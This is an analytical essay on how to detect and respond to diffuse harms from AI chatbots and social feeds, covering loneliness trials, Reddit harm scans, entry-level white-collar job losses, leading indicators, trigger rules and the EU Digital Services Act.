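In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked more than 30 AI assistants in their browsers for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Their general emotional state and the time they spent working did not measurably change.

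The true effect may well be smaller than 0.10 SD. In a trial this precise, only an estimate of about 0.09 SD or more would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.03 SD, any significant result in that direction would have overstated it about threefold. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. But 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

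Still, the French and American trials support each other, since adding AI conversations made people lonelier and taking AI away made them less lonely. The effect may differ between chatbots. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester both with and without the app, but significantly faster among people who had it. A chatbot that encourages people to see their friends could plausibly have the opposite effect to one that takes up their evenings.

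Few studies last longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and participants chose to use a companion rather than being assigned to use one. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

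Future trials could also control the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes month-long trials in which researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. This let them compare different strengths of the same behaviour, and repeated conversations with a single one. The strength of the behaviour is closer to a drug dose than the number of minutes a person spends with a chatbot.

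### What people say outside the chat

People also complain about AI in public. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested how quickly such complaints reveal a new harm. In a study published in October 2026, they scanned Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model classed about 575,000 of 5.7 million posts as describing harm or distress related to AI.

Around 8,500 of those expressed grief at the loss of an AI companion. Their number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. Both peaks were visible within days. Some users wrote about losing the model as if a person had died, so a company that withdraws a model to protect its users may distress some of them.

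Rowe and colleagues checked the model's sorting by hand. Of 50 posts it had classed as describing harm, 35 did (a precision of 70%). Of 50 it had rejected, one should have been included. They calculate from this that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies only to the sample, which had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. Overall, the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the model missed roughly 100,000 and caught about 80%. The sample contained only one wrongly rejected post, which is too little evidence for a firm estimate of the share caught.

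The model sorted posts into specific kinds of harm, and 89% of its labels in a small test were right. The two human checkers agreed on only 72% of the posts, which shows how vague many complaints are.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and harms to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power, were too rare to get their own category. A scan like this works well for detecting a sudden loss that people can name, but not a gradual rise in loneliness.

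### What the records leave out

Chat records can similarly miss harm that comes from ordinary use. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had begun asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. If the assistant had been making people lonelier by replacing those exchanges, the harm came from ordinary questions about recipes or spreadsheets, which a classifier for emotional reliance would not flag.

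Protecting privacy also makes slow changes harder to see. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a user who became dependent over 200 unremarkable chats. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers had to study the trend in rated conversations instead. Keeping all conversations for years would help researchers but would expose users to leaks and misuse.

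Volunteers can partly solve this by sharing their records and answering questionnaires, which reveal loneliness that doesn't show in the records. The records can also correct what people remember about their own use. At the follow-up in Zhao and colleagues' study, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but the usage data that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

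No provider has records of every chatbot conversation. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company logs the conversation. If a large provider made its chatbot less affectionate, some users who were attached to it might move to open models. The rate of emotional reliance in the provider's records would then fall even if those users were no better off.

Providers also decide what to publish. OpenAI chose the definitions, classifiers and date for its estimates, and warned that future figures may not be comparable. Anthropic's study was more open, since it includes the instructions given to the models and findings unflattering to Claude. Other companies could use the same instructions to study their own chatbots, but outsiders cannot repeat the study without the conversations.

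Courts may force companies to make some of these records public. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and other families followed. They allege that the company released GPT-4o despite known safety problems, and they blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

These are allegations of severe harm to identifiable people. A claim that OpenAI ignored known problems depends on what the company knew, so any internal estimates of users' distress could become evidence. Such estimates would show that OpenAI knew many of its users were in distress, but not that ChatGPT had caused it. Like the lawsuits against Meta, these suits may discourage other providers from making such estimates.

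## Which indicators would give early warning, and who must act on them?

People are usually already in trouble by the time distress appears in a provider's chat records, so an early warning needs a *leading indicator*, a measurement that changes before the harm occurs. The number of people in treatment for depression is a *lagging indicator*, because it changes afterwards.

Hiring figures can reveal a change earlier than total staff numbers. Suppose a firm has 1,000 office staff, of whom 100 are beginners. Each year 40 beginners leave or are promoted, and the firm hires 40 more. If the firm hires only 30, hiring falls by 25% at once. A year later it has 10% fewer beginners, but its total staff has fallen by only 1% if nothing else has changed.

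Even a leading indicator such as the hiring rate can mislead. The firm will eventually settle at 75 beginners and 30 hires a year. Its hiring rate will then be 40% of its beginners, the same as at the start, although a quarter of the beginner jobs will be gone. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found something similar in US government records of workers aged 22 to 24. In the industries most exposed to AI, their hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because the rate is divided by the number of these workers employed, and that number had fallen.

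### What makes an indicator useful

Besides moving early, a good indicator should:

- measure the thing people are worried about, and not just something easier to count;
- have a baseline from before the product arrived;
- allow a comparison between people with more and less exposure to the product;
- be hard for the company it might embarrass to manipulate.

A *regret survey*, which asks users whether they wish they had spent their time differently, is a better sign of harm than viewing time. But a company that runs its own survey can skew the answers by asking straight after a funny video. It is harder for the company to influence an *independent panel*, a standing random sample of people who answer the same questions every few months and, if they agree, share records of what they use.

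| Indicator | Moves early? | Baseline from before? | Comparison by exposure? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds: company's regret survey | Yes | Only if it began before the ranking changed | Yes | No |
| Feeds and chatbots: independent panel on mood and time with friends | Fairly | Only if it began before launch | Yes, if members share usage records | Mostly |
| Feeds and chatbots: school absences, clinic visits | No, many people seek help late or never | Often decades | Rarely, since nobody records app use | Yes |
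| Chatbots: provider's count of distressed users | Partly | No | Yes, but only among users | No |
| Work: beginners hired, from payrolls | Yes | Yes | By occupation | Yes |
| Work: adverts for entry-level jobs | Yes | Yes | By occupation | No |
| Work: unemployment rate | No | Yes | Poorly | Yes |

Job adverts do badly on the last test because some employers advertise jobs they don't mean to fill. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) cites an analysis that put these "ghost" jobs at 18–22% of online listings in 2024.

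For feeds and chatbots, the panel looks like the best choice, with school and clinic data used to check whether changes in its answers accompany changes in people's lives. Its main weakness is that someone has to start and pay for it before any sign of trouble appears. For work, payroll data are the strongest source and already show a signal.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US reported in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

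If AI reduces graduate hiring, the harm seems diffuse. A layoff has a date and an identifiable victim, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't know whether the job would have existed without AI.

The 1.5 million shortfall is the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. If growth had slowed after 2019 by some 215,000 jobs a year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the entire shortfall. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

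The publishers also have interests that could bias their findings, though not all in the same direction. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. As a retraining charity, RAISE US has a reason to find that workers need retraining. AI companies might want to avoid blame, or might welcome the suggestion that their products can do office work.

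### What could separate AI from interest rates?

A national total can't distinguish the causes, because each would reduce the number of office jobs. But each would spread the losses differently across workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for these differences in a sample of payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

One study ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The cause was slower hiring, since young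 people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the payroll records show |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The largest losses in jobs sensitive to rates, then a recovery | Exposed jobs are less sensitive on average, and adjusting for this barely changes the estimate; the gap kept widening long after rates peaked |
| Correction of pandemic over-hiring | Losses mainly in technology, ending near the pre-pandemic position | The gap remains without technology firms; exposed jobs were back near their earlier relative position by November 2022, then fell below it |
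| Remote work | Losses only in jobs that people can do from home | Losses in other exposed jobs too |
| AI doing beginners' tasks | Losses where people use AI to automate work, but not where it assists them | This pattern, strongest among the youngest workers |

The last row is the best evidence for AI, because the rival explanations give no reason to expect it. (It relies on Anthropic's classification of how people use Claude, so one of the companies concerned supplied part of the measurement.)

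The argument that AI did not cause the decline in entry-level jobs rests mostly on timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who work for Google, argue that the decline began months before ChatGPT's release, and they blame "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades", as quoted in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives a similar finding in its title. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is almost as hard to explain by AI, since few firms could have handed beginners' work to the models of 2022 within weeks.

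In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly concede the point. When they adjust for changes that affected each firm as a whole, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They think other factors at least partly caused the earlier losses.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applied the same ranking of occupations to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young workers in "exposed" jobs did relatively badly then too, before generative AI chatbots existed. So employers may simply stop hiring beginners in office work first in any slowdown. The payroll estimate also shrinks after adjustment for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at what universities teach.

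Comparisons between firms give conflicting results on whether junior job losses are linked to AI use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, researchers found the same losses among young workers but no link to whether their employers encouraged AI use.

Interest rates alone now seem a poor explanation for the relative fall in young people's employment, since Tucker estimates that they account for at most a quarter of it. A general shortage of vacancies matters more. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) finds that this shortage explains the largest share of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025. AI has probably contributed too, more clearly since 2024, but nobody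 can yet say how much.

AI is unlikely to explain most of the 1.5 million shortfall. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that if every job lost among young, highly exposed workers had added one person to the unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is about 170,000 people, or a ninth of the shortfall. The gap has widened since ChatGPT's early years, so the share may be larger now. But AI could account for the rest only if it were also holding back experienced workers, and the payroll records show little sign of that.

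Atkinson's figure also shows why the unemployment rate gives poor early warning. A change of 0.1 points is too small to distinguish from the rate's ordinary movements. Studies that find "no effect" are also largely inconclusive. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen started from surveys in which American workers say AI saves them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. They re-ran two comparisons that had found no clear fall in employment, and neither was precise enough to rule out that employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the hours saved.

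By the test in the first section, this is a signal and not yet a harm with a known cause, but the outcome is clearly bad for the people affected. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took work in lower-paying sectors.

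### What nobody collected beforehand

American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports into career histories. But Beech explains that the linked records give the worker's industry and not their occupation, so they don't distinguish a bank's trainee analysts from its cleaners. Surveys of firms often record only whether they use AI, and nobody connects the answers to what happened to the staff.

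Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) makes eleven recommendations, including adding occupations to the quarterly figures, linking firms' answers about AI to their workers' records, and having AI companies share data on business customers with statistical agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* recommends fuller wage records over extra questions in the government's survey of job openings, which was not designed to track individual workers. ITIF's *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* points out that staff often start using AI before their employer officially adopts it, so workers need to be surveyed too. Meng and Chen want data on hours of AI use for each occupation, because a ranking of what AI could do may be a bad guide to what people do with it.

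If these records had existed from 2018, researchers could now compare firms before and after they adopted AI. They still couldn't be sure what caused any changes, since a firm already planning to shrink may buy AI for that reason. A staggered launch would have helped more, and an AI company could still try one with its next workplace product. It could offer the product to a randomly chosen group of business customers six months before the others, and a statistical agency could track hiring in both groups, though six months may be too short for hiring plans to change.

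### Agreeing on the response in advance

The gap among young workers was 15% in the payroll data up to July 2025 and 19% by June 2026. The Stanford lab publicly releases updates, but publishing them doesn't require anyone to act, whatever they show. Similarly, the mechanics who measured an Alaska Airlines jackscrew at exactly its wear limit had no clear rule about what to do next.

A *trigger* is a rule, agreed before the data arrive, that turns a measurement into a decision. It needs a threshold, a named person who must decide, a deadline, and a default response that takes effect if the evidence is still unclear when the deadline passes. Two might look like this:

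| | Feed | Beginners' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Low mood in an independent panel, in regions with and without a new ranking | Employment at ages 22–25 in exposed jobs, compared with other jobs |
| Threshold | 0.02 SD worse with the new ranking | 10% behind for two quarters |
| Who decides | The head of the regulator | The labour secretary |
| Deadline | 60 days | 90 days |
| Default | The launch stops where it is for a year, and the panel continues | A subsidy for first jobs starts in half of all districts, chosen at random |

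The threshold for the feed is deliberately set below the 0.03 SD effect that people are worried about. Suppose 17,400 panel members have the new ranking, 17,400 don't, and the only noise is sampling error. If the true effect is 0.03 SD, a threshold of 0.03 would miss it half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. A threshold of 0.02 would catch it 82% of the time, and would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time if the ranking were harmless. Where measurements arrive every month, a cumulative-sum alarm like those hospitals have tried would work better.

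The default matters most for diffuse harm because the evidence will usually still be unclear at the deadline. Without one, uncertainty benefits whoever gains from delay, as it did with Vioxx.

How sure people should be that a harm is real before they respond depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If failing to respond to a real harm is ten times worse than responding to an imaginary one, a response is worthwhile whenever 10p > 1 − p, where p is the probability that the harm is real. That is true for any p above one in eleven, or about 9%. The ratio is a political judgement, and people can argue about it more honestly before they know whose product is suspected of causing harm.

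Both defaults in the table are also experiments. Halting a launch leaves some regions without the new ranking for comparison, and a subsidy in randomly chosen districts would show whether it gets young people hired. The subsidy makes sense whether AI or interest rates caused the gap, so it can begin before anyone settles the cause. The cause matters later, when a government decides whether to make the subsidy permanent.

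### Europe's attempt

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a legal duty to look for diffuse harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and work in stages:

1. Each year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These include effects on elections, on children and on people's mental wellbeing.
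2. It takes reasonable measures to reduce the risks it has found.
3. An independent auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, checks its compliance every year.
4. Researchers can apply for internal data to study these risks. A national regulator vets each application, under rules that took effect in October 2025.
5. The European Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

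The company that runs the feed would therefore have to consider its users' mood even if no user had ever complained. But the Act does not require it to measure mood, set a threshold or keep a baseline. A company could review the published studies, call the evidence mixed and do nothing more. The Act also fits some products badly. A companion chatbot whose users publish nothing to each other, for example, is neither a platform nor a search engine in any ordinary sense.

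Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and reached preliminary findings two years later. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026).

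These cases concern the design of the product, so the Commission doesn't have to prove how many people became ill. It is acting on a hazard before anyone has measured the loss. This is a sensible way to deal with harms that are hard to count, but it makes mistakes easier. If endless scrolling turns out to have little effect on users' mood, the companies could remove it and leave the real cause in place, and without a baseline nobody would find out.

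Journalists and outside researchers have lost some of the tools they relied on to monitor social media. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open mainly to approved academics and nonprofits. Twitter, now X, had ended free access to its data the year before. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

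Legal access to internal data doesn't fully replace tools like CrowdTangle. Researchers who apply for the data have to explain what they want to study, which works for testing a known suspicion. Someone browsing CrowdTangle could notice something nobody had suspected. Neither could find out how users felt if the company never asked them.

### Who should watch, and who should decide?

| | Access | Independence | Power to act |
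|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Complete records, and can run experiments | Low: its managers gain from growth | Can change the product tomorrow, if managers agree |
| Regulator | Can demand records, but has to know what to ask for | Independent of the company, less so of politicians | Orders and fines, after years of procedure |
| Independent investigators | Whatever the company or the law allows | High, unless the company funds them | None beyond publishing |
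| Public panel | Only its members' answers and records, but across many products | High, with stable public funding | None |

No group in the table is strong in every column. Facebook's researchers had the access but not the power to act, as the refusal to extend the ranking fix showed. A regulator has that power but seldom notices a slow change on its own.

The work therefore has to be divided. A public panel can do the routine measuring, because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill or on anyone already suspecting harm. When its measurements cross a threshold, independent investigators should get access to the company's records within weeks, and the regulator should decide by the deadline. The company's own team is still essential for finding out which part of the product is responsible. The company should also have to publish the studies it stops, such as Project Mercury.

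### When monitoring becomes paperwork

Monitoring can also get worse over time. Suppose a platform bases its first risk assessment on a survey of 20,000 people, half of whom have a new ranking, and sees nothing alarming in the results. The following year the team reuses the text and changes the dates. In the third year a manager notices that nobody has ever acted on the survey and cuts it to 2,000 people. By the formula for product tests, this raises the smallest effect the survey can reliably detect from 0.04 SD to about 0.125 SD. The team still delivers the report on time, with nothing alarming in it, and an auditor who checks only whether the company carried out an assessment will approve it.

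Nobody in this story breaks a rule, and neither did the airline when it stretched its maintenance intervals. Official statistics can also deteriorate without anyone intending it. Beech notes that the response rate of the survey behind the US unemployment figures has fallen over the past decade.

False alarms speed this up, because people respond to them by raising the threshold. That is sometimes the right decision, but someone the alarm doesn't inconvenience should make it and should have to publish the reason.

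An auditor could also test the monitoring itself by secretly adding 0.05 SD to one group's scores before the analysts receive a year's data, then checking whether they report the rise. Airports similarly test their screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of harmless bags. A team that had cut its survey to 2,000 people would probably miss the planted rise, and the auditor would know that its reports of no harm were very weak evidence. Companies could also state in every report the smallest effect they could detect, which would take almost no work and would reveal such a cut immediately.

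### Panics, privacy and lost benefits

In 2020, the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics. Adults have worried about what novels, radio, television and video games were doing to the young. Each time, politicians ask scientists for answers, the scientists start from scratch, and a newer technology draws the public's attention away before they finish. Judging by this record, most alarms about AI will be false, and a permanent system for raising them might only make the panics more frequent.

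The record should lower anyone's starting estimate that a new product is harmful. Suppose two of every 20 new products do real damage, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful products but also goes off for 10% of harmless ones. On average, it would raise 1.6 true alarms and 1.8 false ones, so slightly more than half would be false. That is a good reason to choose defaults that are easy to adopt and reverse. Measurement should still continue, because panics thrive where nobody has a baseline. Orben complains that research keeps restarting, and a panel that asks the same questions about one technology after another would at least give researchers a starting point. If the panel's results stay below the alarm threshold for five years, the people who are worried ought to concede part of their case.

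Some indicators raise stronger privacy objections than others. Linking everybody's chat account to their medical records seems unnecessary when a panel of about 35,000 consenting people could detect an effect of 0.03 SD. Relying on consent could bias the results, since people who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse. Analysts can check for this by also surveying people who won't share their records but will answer questions.

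Surveying such a panel twice a year would cost $700,000, assuming $10 per person per survey. That is less than two minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, but it would be a serious burden for a small chatbot company. It therefore makes more sense for a public body to run one panel covering many products and charge the companies according to their size.

The benefits that people forgo are harder to count. A rule that delays a harmful update would also delay one that made a chatbot flatter users less, and a product that makes the average user slightly lonelier may make some users less lonely. Stopping a launch partway limits the loss to the regions still waiting. When the harm is to employment, the response doesn't have to restrict the technology. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on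 creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If AI turned out not to be why young people weren't being hired, the country would have paid for some extra carers and teachers without anyone having to give up the software.
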